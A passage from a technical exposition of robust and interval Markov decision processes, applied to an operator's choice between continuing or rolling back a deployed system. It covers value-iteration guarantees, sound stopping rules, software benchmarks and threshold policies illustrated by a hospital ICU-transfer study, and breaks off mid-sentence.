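Besides identifying the robust policy, the two limits show that continuing in the normal state is right in every model the ranges allow. The robust policy is worth at least 20.9 in that state whatever the true probabilities are, while rolling back is worth 0. An operator who prefers minimax regret or a Bayesian average to maximin would therefore also continue.

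In the warning state, by contrast, continuing for one more period and choosing well afterwards is worth between −11.2 and 77.0. Rolling back is worth 0, which falls within that range, so the better action depends on the decision rule. Data about what happens after a warning would probably help this operator more than additional data about the normal state alone.

How low would the incident rate in warning have to be before the robust policy kept the system running? Hold the other ranges as they are and lower only the upper end of this one. At the switching point, warning is worth exactly 0 and normal is worth 20.9, so continuing breaks even when

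$$10-1000\,u+0.9\times 0.2\times 20.9=0$$

The solution is $u$ ≈ 1.4%, compared with a break-even rate in warning of just under 2% at the midpoints. The opponent sets recovery to 20% instead of 30%, which alone would lower the threshold to about 1.65%. The rest of the drop occurs because returning to the normal state is worth less in the worst case.

An operator who uses maximin and wants to keep the system running through warnings therefore needs evidence that lowers the upper end of the range from 2.5% to below 1.4%. Even a very precise estimate at the current midpoint of 1.5% would not be enough while the other ranges stay this wide.

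### What the theorems promise

Dean and colleagues, who call interval MDPs "bounded-parameter" MDPs, state three theorems about the algorithm. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) give the full theory in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*.

If the operator has already fixed a policy, the algorithm skips the choice of action and only searches for the worst or best probabilities. One theorem guarantees that it converges, in every state, to the lowest and highest value that this policy has in any model in the set. The table gives the results for the two policies that matter here, with the values at the midpoints for comparison.

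| Policy | Normal: worst | Midpoints | Best | Warning: worst | Midpoints | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue (nominal) | −11 | 45 | 85 | −56 | 19 | 77 |
| Roll back on a warning (robust) | 21 | 36 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the policy is fixed, only the opponent has decisions to make. Grand-Clément uses this to explain why the ordinary theory still applies. The opponent faces its own MDP, in which the actions are the allowed distributions and the rewards are the operator's rewards with the sign reversed. Finding the worst case for a policy is therefore the same kind of problem as finding the best policy for a known model.

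Another theorem shows that the algorithm converges to the lowest and highest optimal values over all models in the set, where a model's optimal value is the value of the best policy for that model. In the running example, these are 20.9 and 85.4 in the normal state, and 0 and 77.0 in the warning state.

The most important theorem for an operator concerns the pessimistic policy, which this text calls the robust policy. It takes the best action in each state according to the worst-case values. In every model in the set, it achieves at least the algorithm's lower bound, and no other policy has a higher lower bound. With two states and two actions, only four policies depend on the current state alone, so anyone can check this by hand. Starting from normal, the four policies' worst-case values are 20.9 for rolling back on a warning, −10.6 for always continuing, and 0 for the two that roll back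 straight away.

The proof of convergence is short. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, then for a fixed action and fixed probabilities, the discounted averages they produce differ by at most γ$d$. Taking the lowest average over all allowed probabilities, and then the highest result over all actions, cannot widen that gap. Each round therefore reduces the largest error in any guess to at most γ times its previous size, just as in ordinary value iteration. Jafarpour and Coogan also prove that, for any model in the set, the worst-case update never gives more than the ordinary update and the best-case update never gives less. When to stop iterating, and how accurate the bound is at that point, are separate questions.

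The upper limit of 85 applies to the best policy in the best model. The robust policy can't reach it because it gives up the income after every warning. Its range in the normal state is 21 to 62, so an operator who reports "between 21 and 85" for the robust policy has mixed up two of the theorems.

The guarantee also concerns the average outcome, so a single deployment can do worse. In the worst model, the robust policy ends with an incident instead of a rollback about 3% of the time (ignoring deployments that end for unrelated reasons), and the operator then loses 1,000. The guarantee covers only models in the set.

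When incident rates are at the midpoints of their ranges, the robust policy lowers the operator's value by about 9 in the normal state, or a fifth, and by 19 in the warning state. It improves the worst case by about 32 and 56, respectively. Whether that is a good trade depends on how plausible one finds the ends of the ranges.

### Does it matter who moves first?

In the game, the opponent sees the operator's action before picking the probabilities, but this gives the opponent no advantage. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the value is the same whether the operator moves first, the opponent moves first, or they take turns.

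Grand-Clément explains that the opponent may choose probabilities separately for each state and action (an assumption called rectangularity), so it can prepare the worst ones for every action in advance and doesn't need to see which action the operator takes.

In the running example, this means that an operator who learned all the true probabilities before choosing a policy would still get only 20.9 from normal if those probabilities were the worst ones the ranges allow. The floor is low because the ranges allow a rather bad system. Better information would not change that system's value, but it could show that the true system is a different one.

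The same reasoning limits what an operator can gain by learning from the system's record. Iyengar notes that against fixed probabilities, a policy that depends only on the current state is not the best one. A policy that adapts to the record may achieve a higher value if the system is better than feared, but it can't raise the guaranteed value, because no policy achieves more than 20.9 in the worst model.

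### From merged states to confidence regions

Methods for solving an MDP against a set of possible probabilities are older than the interval version. Iyengar credits J. K. Satia and R. E. Lave with a rudimentary robust policy iteration, published in 1973. To find a policy's worst case, they alternated between computing its values and picking the worst probabilities for those values. Iyengar points out that they did not show that this procedure converges.

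Dean and colleagues began using intervals because their models had too many states to solve. They merged states that behave almost alike and used ranges to cover the differences. The bounds computed for the small model also hold for the large one. The theorems apply regardless of where the ranges come from, so an operator can use them with ranges from incident records. The team tried the method only on what it called "toy" problems and described its experimental results as "of questionable value".

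Statistical error became the central concern in the next decade. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed similar algorithms to protect the policy against errors in estimated probabilities. In his report, Iyengar criticizes an early version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work for using the robust Bellman equation without proving that its solution is the robust value. Nilim and El Ghaoui later based their account on their proof that the order of moves does not matter.

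Both preferred other sets to intervals. Their main choice was a region around the estimated distribution, measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The data and a chosen confidence level determine the region's size. Nilim and El Ghaoui warned that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to overly cautious policies. This objection is fair when there are many next states, because separate ranges allow combinations that the data as a whole make implausible. It is less of a problem with three next states, as in the running example, and ranges have the advantage that an engineer can read and challenge each one.

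Iyengar also tested the approach on a problem close to a pause decision. In each period, the decision maker either stops and collects a reward or takes a loss to continue, while a system with 100 or 200 states moves at random. Iyengar generated the probabilities and rewards at random, then estimated the probabilities from a simulated record. With 95% confidence regions, the robust policy's value was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's at the point estimates, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high.

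Iyengar suggests this may be because the two policies differed in only a few states. The running example is similar, since the policies choose different actions in only one state and the loss in the normal state is about 19%. However, three simulated problems are weak evidence, and we can learn little from random rewards about systems in which a single incident outweighs a hundred good periods.

### Software and problem size

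The extra computing time is also modest in practice. Iyengar timed robust and ordinary value iteration on random problems with 500 states and ten actions. The robust version used an approximation to the relative-entropy regions whose inner step also relies on sorting. Both versions needed a little over 150 rounds, but the robust one took about 8.8 seconds and the ordinary one 4.7. With 2,000 states, the robust version took about 650 seconds and the ordinary one 136, though Iyengar had not yet optimized the code.

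Suilen and colleagues list PRISM and Storm, two established programs for checking probabilistic models, as offering basic support for interval MDPs. IntervalMDP.jl, a package for the programming language Julia, is more specialized. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, describe how it runs the sorting step on a graphics processor. Sorting is easy to split into parallel comparisons. To hand out the leftover probability in parallel too, rather than one state at a time, the program first computes running totals of the gaps between lower and upper bounds. It can then use these totals to calculate each state's share independently.

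They compared the package with PRISM and an older program, bmdp-tool, on 35 models from the literature. The task was to find the policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching a goal within 200 steps. The largest model had 42,634 states, three actions and about 48 million transitions, each with its own range. The table gives the computing times for that model on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

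| Program | Time for the largest model |
|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 seconds |
| PRISM | 1,235 seconds |
| IntervalMDP.jl, ordinary processor | 372 seconds |
| IntervalMDP.jl, graphics processor | 30 seconds |

For models with fewer than about 25,000 transitions, the graphics processor is not worth using, because the overhead of starting it outweighs the gain.

Most models of pause and rollback decisions are far smaller than this. An operator who distinguishes five warning levels, ten warning ages and four software versions needs 200 states, about as many as a robot model in the same benchmark, which has 207 states and 2,784 transitions. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. Choosing a few thousand defensible ranges is much harder than solving the model, which is a good reason to keep the number of states small.

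In the 2024 version of IntervalMDP.jl, rewards belong to states, not to actions or transitions. To enter the running example, the operator therefore has to make the incident its own state with a one-time reward of −1,111, because the program counts the loss one period later and multiplies it by 0.9. Rolling back also needs its own state, with a one-time reward of −11.1, to cancel the reward of 10 that the current state gives regardless of the action.

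Lower bounds of zero are common when a record contains no incidents. Suilen and colleagues define interval MDPs so that every possible transition has a lower bound above zero, because for some objectives the program must first work out which states can reach which. Discounted rewards do not require this, and the sorting step works just as well with a lower bound of zero.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the name interval value iteration for a different procedure, which includes the same sorting step but has a hostile opponent in both runs. One run starts from 0 and the other from 1, the lowest and highest possible probabilities of success, and the two approximate the same worst-case value from below and above. The distance between them measures how close the calculation is to finishing. In the running example, by contrast, the distance between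 20.9 and 85.4 comes from the operator's limited knowledge of the system, so further computing will not reduce it.

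## When can the computed bound be trusted?

After ten rounds of interval value iteration, the value of the normal state in the running example was 19.5 in the worst case and 56.4 in the best, a range about 37 wide. The finished calculation gives 20.9 to 85.4, a range about 65 wide. An operator who stopped after ten rounds would have understated the uncertainty, because the best-case value still had to rise by 29.

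Those 29 points are numerical error, which more computing removes. Only data can narrow the finished range.

The worst-case run starts from 0, which the operator can always secure by rolling back, so its values rise toward 20.9 and never pass it. Stopping at 19.5 therefore gives a valid guarantee, though a slightly low one. But if a program computes a chance of harm in the same way, a result that is too low makes the system look safer than it is.

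### A small last change can hide a large error

Many programs stop when the values barely change from one round to the next. With discounting, the operator can work out how much error this leaves. If the last round changed no state's value by more than $d$, the next round can change them by at most γ$d$, the one after by at most γ²$d$, and so on. All the changes still to come add up to at most

$$\gamma d+\gamma^2 d+\gamma^3 d+\dots=\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}$$

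With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is at most nine times the last change. In the best-case run, the error is about 8.9 times the last change, so the bound is nearly exact. In the worst-case run, it is about 3.2 times the last change.

With a discount factor of 0.999, the error in the computed value can be 999 times the last change. This factor is realistic for a system that the operator reviews daily and expects to run for a thousand days. If the system earns 10 a day and never has an incident, it is worth 10,000. Value iteration from zero needs about 6,900 rounds before the change drops below 0.01, and the result is then about 9,990, which is 10 too low. An operator who compared this result with a separately computed value of 9,995 for the earlier version would roll back by mistake.

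By the same formula, to get within 0.1 of the true value, the program should stop only when the last change is below about 0.011 for a factor of 0.9, or 0.0001 for a factor of 0.999. It must check the largest change across all states. If it checked only the warning state in the running example's midpoint model, it would stop too early, because that state's value stays at exactly 0 for four rounds and then climbs to 19.

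Many safety questions involve no discounting, and without it the size of the last change alone does not bound the remaining error. Suppose a trial can end with an incident or with certification, and each has a 0.05% chance per period. The trial then has a 50% chance of ending with an incident. Value iteration from zero computes the chance of an incident within one period, then within two, and so on. If the program stops at the first change below 0.001, it stops after one round and reports 0.05%. Even a tolerance of one millionth leaves an error of about 0.001. The changes are small because incidents are rare and each period adds little to the total, so the program can stop well before it reaches the true value.

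Haddad and Monmege showed in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2016) that established software makes this mistake. Their test is like moving a token along a row of 21 squares. The token starts in the middle and first moves left or right with equal chance. Each later move takes it one square further out or back to the middle, again with equal chance. By symmetry, it ends at the left edge half the time.

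With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after ten rounds and returned 0.00098. With changes measured relative to the size of the values instead, it stopped after 780 rounds and returned 0.198. It reported convergence both times.

The usual rule mostly works, but it can give large errors even on models that weren't contrived to break it. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) tested the rule on 294 combinations of models and questions from PRISM's own benchmark collection, with a tolerance of one millionth. The error exceeded the tolerance in 67 of them, but it exceeded 0.001 in only two and 0.01 in none. The paper also describes a simplified model of an error handler, built for other work, for which the rule gave a probability of 0.329 instead of 0.687.

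### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege solve this problem with two-sided iteration, which approaches the true value from below and from above at once. The true value always lies between the two runs, so the program can stop when they nearly meet. On the row of 21 squares, this took 10,548 rounds and gave a range from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

They also proved a limit on the number of rounds. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let $I$ be a number of steps within which the system has some chance of ending, whatever the operator does. Every $I$ steps, the chance of ending is at least η to the power $I$, so the distance shrinks by at least that fraction. To bring it below ε, the program needs at most

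$$I\left\lceil\frac{\log\varepsilon}{\log(1-\eta^{I})}\right\rceil$$

rounds. For the row of squares that is about 71,000, nearly seven times the actual number. For the trial it is about 13,800, and the actual number is 6,905. A computer finishes either calculation almost immediately, but the limit grows very quickly if a system can end only through a long chain of unlikely steps.

Two-sided iteration also works for the worst-case value in the running example. Both runs assume a hostile opponent. The lower run starts at 0 and the upper run at 100, the value of earning 10 forever.

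| Round | Normal: lower | Normal: upper | Continuing in warning: lower | Continuing in warning: upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 94.6 | −15.0 | 72.8 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 78.1 | −13.4 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 61.2 | −12.5 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 17.8 | 46.6 | −12.0 | −0.8 |
| 28 | 20.9 | 21.0 | −11.2 | −11.2 |

By round 7, even the upper bound on the value of continuing in the warning state is below 0, the value of rolling back. The robust policy is therefore certain, although the value of the normal state could still be between 17.8 and 46.6. An operator who needs only the decision can stop there. An operator who also wants the guaranteed value to within 0.1 needs 28 rounds, or 24 rounds of the lower run alone with the discount formula. Two-sided iteration is therefore convenient but not necessary when future values are discounted.

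A probability can start with bounds of 0 and 1, but an undiscounted total, such as the expected cost of all repairs, has no obvious upper bound. Baier and colleagues construct one by bounding the expected number of visits to each state. If the chance of ever returning to a state is at most $r$, the expected number of visits is at most 1/(1 − $r$). Multiplying this by the largest reward in the state bounds the state's contribution to the total.

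The computed upper value can temporarily move away from the true value. In one small model with a true value of 12, an upper value that starts at 14 rises to 16 after one update. The algorithm therefore keeps the old upper value whenever the new one is higher.

Optimistic value iteration needs less computation. It first runs only from below, then guesses an upper value for each state. In the running example, the lower values after 20 rounds are 20.8 in normal and 0 in warning. Suppose the program adds 1 to each, guessing 21.8 and 1. One more worst-case update lowers the guesses to 21.7 and 0. Further updates cannot raise them, and they converge to the true values, so both guesses must have been high enough. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) compared methods for undiscounted problems in ordinary MDPs in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, and found value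 iteration, including this variant, a sensible default.

### Cycles that the operator need never leave

Without discounting, the upper run can get stuck. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) illustrates this with two states, $p$ and $q$. The system always moves from $p$ to $q$. In $q$, the operator can either stay in the cycle and earn nothing, or finish and earn 1. Both states are worth 1.

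The lower run starts at 0 and reaches the correct value of 1 in two rounds. Suppose the upper run starts at 10. In $q$, exiting is worth 1, but staying seems to be worth 10, the current upper value of the state it leads to. The update picks the larger number, so $q$ stays at 10 and so does $p$. Every later round is the same, so the distance between the two runs remains 9. The upper run gets stuck in the same way from any starting value above 1.

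Pauses can easily create such cycles, because a paused system earns nothing and the operator can extend the pause at every review. In the upper run, the pause keeps its high value because of a reward that the operator can postpone forever. A discount factor of 0.9 would prevent this by shrinking the value of staying by a tenth each round, and exiting would look better after 22 rounds.

Haddad and Monmege fix the undiscounted case before the iteration starts. They search the model for end components, which are groups of states where the operator could stay forever. If the goal is to maximize the chance of success, they merge each group into one state and keep only the actions that can lead out of it. A group with no way out counts as failure. In the example, $p$ and $q$ become one state whose only useful action is to exit, and its upper value drops from 10 to 1 in the next round.

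### Adding the opponent

Haddad and Monmege also covered interval MDPs, but in their version the policy chooses the probabilities as well as the actions, so nobody plays against the operator. Meggendorfer and colleagues extended two-sided iteration to the worst case. For undiscounted totals, their algorithm has four steps:

1. Merge each group of states in which the operator could stay forever without earning anything.
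2. Find the states with infinite value. For the others, set the lower value to 0 and the upper value to a safe ceiling.
3. In each round, apply the robust Bellman update to both sets of values. The opponent picks the worst probabilities for each set separately.
4. Stop when the two values of the starting state differ by no more than the chosen precision.

The third step uses the usual sorting method for intervals and similar shortcuts for other uncertainty sets. Some earlier programs instead listed every extreme choice open to the opponent and solved the resulting game, but that list can be very long. A formula in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* shows that a single action with 21 possible next states can give the opponent about 3.9 million extreme choices.

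The undiscounted version requires rewards that are never negative, so it works for a total of costs alone or for the chance of an incident, but not for the running example's mix of earnings and losses. The discounted version doesn't require merging.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification* describes another way to free a stuck upper run. The method multiplies the upper values by a factor just below 1 in every round and stops once they have fallen to the lower values or below. The result is never too high, and a factor close enough to 1 makes the error as small as the user likes. But the upper value may drop below the true one, so the distance between the runs no longer measures the error.

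In the trial described above, certification has a 50% chance. With a factor of 0.99, this algorithm would stop after 246 rounds and guarantee only an 11% chance. With 0.9999, it would guarantee about 47%. The algorithm worked much better in the paper's test with 1,600 states, where its limit matched that of an exact algorithm. The exact algorithm fixes the opponent's probabilities, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, changes the probabilities to the worst ones for that solution, and repeats until it settles, which took about five repetitions. For a system whose runs end only through rare events, the exact algorithm or genuine two-sided iteration is safer.

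### When a lower bound is zero

Merging is correct only if the opponent cannot change which next states are possible. Meggendorfer and colleagues call this the constant-support assumption. For intervals, it requires every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero.

A variation on their example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let $p$ be a paused system awaiting repair and $q$ the same system after repair. The operator can wait or restart the system immediately. Restarting is worth 1 from $p$ and 5 from $q$. While the operator waits, the opponent chooses the probability of moving between the two states.

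If the chance of repair in each period is at least 0.1%, the repair will eventually happen. Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce the value, so both states are worth 5 and merging them is correct. Lowering that bound from 0.1% to 0 lets the opponent prevent the repair forever, which reduces the value of $p$ from 5 to 1. A program that merged the two states would still return 5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting for a repair that has a 0.1% chance of happening each period would be worth only about 0.04, so lower bounds of 0.1% and 0 would lead to the same decision.

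Some uncertainty sets with curved boundaries also lack a best or worst choice of probabilities, which intervals always have. Suppose a system succeeds with probability $x$ in each period, fails with probability $x^2$, and otherwise tries again. When $x$ is above 0, its chance of eventually succeeding is 1/(1 + $x$), which approaches 1 as $x$ shrinks. But at $x$ = 0 the system never succeeds or fails, so its chance of success is 0 and no value of $x$ is best.

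For intervals that include zero, Meggendorfer and colleagues offer a slower algorithm. In each round, it uses the current values to guess where the opponent could trap the operator, then lowers the upper values there to the value of the best exit. This works for maximizing total reward and for minimizing the cost of reaching a goal. For long-run averages and some other objectives, the algorithm may have to check every combination of possible next states, though they suspect a faster method exists.

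Whether the assumption is realistic depends on where the ranges come from. Meggendorfer and colleagues consider it natural when engineers know which behaviors are possible but not how often each occurs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification* adds that models learned from data satisfy it, because every transition recorded in the data gets a positive probability.

That second argument is dangerous for incidents, because a model built only from observed transitions treats an incident that has never occurred as impossible. The operator should include such an incident with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound above zero, even though this breaks the assumption. Raising the lower bound slightly above zero would meet the algorithm's requirement, but for events such as repairs it would also mean assuming that they must eventually happen.

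### Speed and software

Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their program with PRISM on four interval models, using a computer with 16 GB of memory. Their program computed upper and lower bounds to within one millionth. PRISM approximated the value only from below and stopped when its estimates barely changed from one step to the next.

| Model | States | Two-sided | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 seconds | 68 seconds |
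| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 seconds | 25 seconds |
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 seconds | 111 seconds |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 seconds | 40 seconds |

Computing the guarantee at most roughly doubled the running time, and differences in programming probably explain part of the variation. The results agreed with PRISM's, so the usual stopping rule caused no errors on these models. The largest model tested, which had about 1.46 million states and a different kind of uncertainty set, took 32 seconds. An earlier program that built the opponent's game explicitly took 26 seconds to solve a 10-by-10 frozen lake and failed to solve a 15-by-15 one within 15 minutes. The new program solved the smaller lake in less than one second and the larger in two seconds.

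They also tried IntervalMDP.jl, which ran out of memory while loading each of the four models. They caution against drawing conclusions from this because the package has a different focus.

In 2024, both PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl were found to use unsound stopping rules for interval models. PRISM has offered two-sided iteration since version 4.4 (July 2017), but the finding shows that interval models did not benefit from it. It is unclear whether the current versions of either program, including PRISM 4.11 (October 9, 2026), have a sound rule for these models.

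Rounding can also cause errors, because the proofs for two-sided iteration assume exact arithmetic. *Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration* (2025) addresses this for ordinary MDPs with a machine-checked program that works with rounded numbers. The paper builds the program into an existing tool, mcsta, and reports that it is highly efficient.

Operators can test their software with the row of 21 squares by entering it as an interval model in which each lower bound equals its upper bound, setting the tolerance to 0.001, and computing the chance of ending at the left edge. A program with a sound rule returns a number within 0.001 of 0.5. A program that fails this test is still usable for discounted problems if the operator sets the tolerance with the formula above.

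## When is the best policy a single cut-off, and does uncertainty make it stricter?

Interval value iteration produces an action for every state. The result is easy to follow with two states, but with 200 it is a long table that few people could check or remember. Most operators would prefer a threshold policy, which is a rule such as "roll back at warning level 3 or above". The operator ranks the states by severity and intervenes in every state at or above a cut-off level. Intervening can mean a pause, a rollback or any other action that replaces continuing. A lower cut-off is stricter because the operator intervenes sooner.

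Cut-offs also shorten the search for a good policy. In *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) studied when a hospital should move patients from a ward to the intensive care unit (ICU). They used ten severity levels, which allow 1,024 policies but only 11 cut-offs, including "never". Simulating one policy took a couple of hours on a laptop, so testing every cut-off takes about a day, while testing every policy would take almost three months. Testing only the cut-offs is safe only if no other policy beats the best cut-off.

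### When is a cut-off best?

Suppose intervening is worth the same amount, $K$, in every state. The operator should then intervene wherever continuing is worth less than $K$. If the value of continuing never increases with severity, these states are the most severe ones, so the best policy is a single cut-off.

A single cut-off is guaranteed to be best if rewards do not rise with severity and a system in a worse state today is at least as likely as one in a better state to be in a bad state next period, wherever one draws the line for "bad". Reliability engineers call the second property an increasing failure rate. Cyrus Derman used it in 1963 to show that a cut-off is best for replacing a machine that wears out.

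The proof is by induction on the rounds of value iteration. The values start at zero everywhere, so they do not rise with severity. If this holds after some round, continuing from a worse state earns no more now and puts more probability on states with low values, so it is worth no more than continuing from a better state. Taking the larger of that amount and $K$ preserves this order. The values therefore do not rise with severity after any round, or in the limit.

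With ranges, the opponent's worst probabilities must have the same property. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty*, give a test that uses only the bounds. For every level, the sum of the upper bounds of all next states at that level or worse must not fall as the current state gets worse, and the sum of the lower bounds of all next states at that level or better must not rise. In the running example, the upper bounds for a warning or an incident next period add up to 15.5% when the current state is normal and rise to 82% when it is warning. The lower bound for being in normal next period falls from 84.5% to 20%. The other sums for these two states also pass.

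Grand-Clément and colleagues take a different route. A patient who stays on the ward for another six hours either remains there or leaves by recovering, crashing (which means an emergency transfer to the ICU) or dying. Let $S_i$ be the chance that a patient at level $i$ remains, and let $o_i$ be the payoff from leaving, weighted by the chance of each way out. Being on the ward is worth at least $F$, the value of transferring the patient now, and at most $C$, the value of recovering in the next period. They require that, from each level to the next,

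$$o_{i+1}\le o_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{S_{i+1}}{S_i}\le\frac{F}{C}$$

Under the two conditions, sicker patients have worse prospects on leaving, and they leave sooner. Waiting at level $i$ leads to at least $S_iF+o_i$ next period, while waiting at level $i+1$ leads to at most $S_{i+1}C+o_{i+1}$. The conditions make the first amount at least as large as the second, so if a transfer beats waiting at one level, it also beats waiting at every higher level.

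Without such conditions, the best policy can be to transfer patients at a mild level but not at a more severe one. In a two-level example from the same paper, a transfer has a payoff of 2. Waiting on the ward has an average payoff of 2.15 at the severe level and slightly less than 2 at the mild level, so only the patient at the mild level should go to the ICU. The example depends on a discount factor of 0.01, which gives future payoffs almost no weight. According to the paper, a real hospital would use a much higher one.

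For a more natural case, suppose the operator of the running example has just installed a software update. The chance of an incident in the first period may be as high as 2.6%, but if nothing happens, the system moves to the normal state. In the worst case, continuing is worth 10 − 26 + 0.9 × 0.974 × 20.9, or about 2, so the robust policy continues. In the warning state, the chance of an incident is at most 2.5%, but the same policy rolls back because a warning lasts longer than the first period after an update. No single limit on the incident rate can produce both decisions, since the policy continues at the higher rate and rolls back at the lower one. An operator who wants one cut-off has to rank states by their prospects, including how long the danger lasts.

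### Transfers to intensive care

Patients who crash on a ward and need an unplanned ICU transfer tend to do worse than patients who are admitted there directly. Moving patients early may save lives, but it can fill beds that others need. The hospitals in the study already scored each patient's chance of deteriorating within the next 12 hours, and updated the score every six hours. Grand-Clément and colleagues divided this score into ten levels and asked at which level doctors should transfer a patient who has not yet crashed.

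The model follows one patient. If doctors leave the patient on the ward, the patient can move to any other level, recover, crash or die during the next six hours. If they transfer the patient early, the model ends with a fixed reward. The discount factor is 0.95 per six-hour period.

| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Six hours on the ward | 100 |
| Recovery on the ward | 5,000 |
| Early transfer to the ICU | about 3,797 |
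| Crash | about 1,867 |
| Death on the ward | 600 |

The payoffs for an early transfer and a crash are averages over survival and death. In the data, 0.09% of patients died after an early transfer and 47.6% after a crash. The other numbers are judgments that express an order of preference. An early transfer has a lower payoff than recovery on the ward because it uses an ICU bed, and the model accounts for scarce beds only through this difference.

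The records cover 296,381 hospitalizations at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. The researchers kept medical patients who arrived through the emergency department and dropped incomplete records and transfers between hospitals, which left 174,632 hospitalizations. The five lowest levels contain about 90% of the patients, and each of the five highest contains about 2%.

From each of the ten levels, a patient can move to any of the ten levels or to one of three outcomes, so the model needs 130 probabilities. For each one, the researchers computed a 95% confidence interval that extends twice as far above the estimate as below it. The interval extends 0.04 percentage points below the estimate at level 1 and 0.43 to 0.47 points below it at levels 6 to 10, which have far fewer patients.

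They turned these intervals into three uncertainty sets. One uses the intervals directly and lets the opponent choose separately at each level, which makes it an interval MDP. The other two describe every level as a mixture of eight shared patterns, so errors at different levels are related. In the narrower one, each probability in a pattern can fall by at most 0.04 points or rise by at most 0.08. The wider one takes its ranges from 10,000 matrices drawn at random within the confidence intervals.

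The best cut-off at the point estimates was level 6, and the robust cut-off was level 5 for all three sets. Level 5 contains 16.9% of the patients, so lowering the cut-off by one level raises the share who qualify for an early transfer from 10.2% to 27.1%.

The researchers then simulated a whole hospital with limited ICU beds, using the worst-case probabilities from the single-patient model. Mortality rose by 18% to 23% in the narrowest set and by 40% to 50% in the other two, depending on the cut-off. Length of stay rose by at most 5%. When they instead drew 20 sets of probabilities at random from the confidence intervals, mortality differed from the original estimate by 3.8% on average and 8.8% at most. Random draws, a common test of a model's sensitivity, give smaller changes because errors in different probabilities partly cancel, while in the worst case they add up. The hospital's true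 worst case could be worse, because these worst-case probabilities were chosen to minimize one patient's payoff, not the hospital's results.

Transferring only the sickest 10% of patients lowered mortality with little effect on ICU occupancy. The same was true in an alternative simulation where patients waited for a bed instead of displacing someone already in the ICU. The journal version, *Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies* (2022), likewise concludes that the robust policy transfers more patients.

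The numerical cut-offs deserve some caution because they depend heavily on the chosen payoffs, as Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also report that their data meet the conditions for a cut-off, but this is hard to reconcile with the published figures. With the payoffs above, $F/C$ is about 0.76, so the chance of remaining on the ward would have to fall by about 24% from each level to the next. If the published shares describe how patients' time on the ward divides among the levels, this implies an average stay of less than 15 hours, whereas the records show an average of 81 hours for patients who never entered the ICU.

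The increasing-failure-rate property seems plausible for these patients, and a cut-off may be best even if the conditions fail, since they are sufficient but not necessary. But the study compared only the 11 cut-offs with one another, so in that case its calculations don't rule out a better policy of another kind.

### Why the robust cut-off is never higher

The move from level 6 to level 5 follows from a theorem in the same paper, which holds that the robust cut-off is never higher than the nominal one. Suppose the nominal policy intervenes in state $i$, and intervening is worth $K$. The argument has four steps:

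1. At the point estimates, continuing from $i$ is worth less than $K$, even if the operator makes the best possible choices afterwards.
2. The robust policy can't beat those best choices at the point estimates. Continuing once and then following the robust policy is therefore also worth less than $K$ there.
3. The point estimates are one of the models in the uncertainty set, and the worst case over the set is at most as good as any single model in it. In the worst case, too, continuing is worth less than $K$.
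4. The robust policy takes whichever action is better in the worst case. Intervening still pays $K$, so the robust policy intervenes.

If $C(i)$ is the value of continuing at the point estimates and $\underline C(i)$ its value in the worst case, the whole argument fits on one line:

$$\underline C(i)\;\le\;C(i)\;<\;K$$

The same steps work for any other model in the set, so the robust cut-off is at least as strict as the best cut-off for each model the operator considers possible. The two cut-offs can be equal, for example when the ranges are narrow or the severity levels are coarse.

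The robust policy intervenes wherever the nominal policy does. The steps do not use the ranking of the states, so this holds whether or not either policy is a cut-off, and doubts about the hospital study's conditions do not affect it.

The argument does need the payoff from intervening to be certain. Step 4 uses the same $K$ as step 1, so the opponent can worsen the result of continuing but not of intervening. In the hospital model, the opponent controls what happens on the ward, but an early transfer always yields 3,797.

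That premise is questionable even for the hospital. The payoff is calculated as if 0.09% of patients die after an early transfer, whatever their level, but the paper's table gives 6.84% mortality at level 10. The benefit of early transfers is also estimated from past records, in which doctors chose whom to transfer. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a lower payoff from transferring raises the cut-off. An opponent who could also reduce this payoff would therefore raise the cut-off, while uncertainty on the ward lowers it, and either effect could be larger.

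### When uncertainty favors continuing

In the running example, the operator should roll back on a warning only if rollback is worth more than always continuing from that state. Always continuing from a warning is worth about 19 at the midpoints of the ranges and −56 in the worst case. Rollback's estimated value must therefore exceed about 19 under the nominal policy, while under the robust policy rollback's worst-case value must exceed −56.

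If the value of rolling back is known with certainty, the robust policy can differ from the nominal policy only by being stricter. For any value between −56 and 19, including the 0 used so far, the robust policy rolls back on a warning and the nominal policy continues. Both policies roll back above 19 and continue below −56.

Now suppose that the earlier version's own safety is uncertain. It earns 3 per period and had no incidents during a short period of use, so the point estimate of its incident rate is 0, but the rate could be as high as 1%. An incident again costs 1,000 and ends the deployment. At the point estimate, rollback is worth 3 / 0.1 = 30, which is above 19, so the nominal policy rolls back on a warning. In the worst case, rollback is worth

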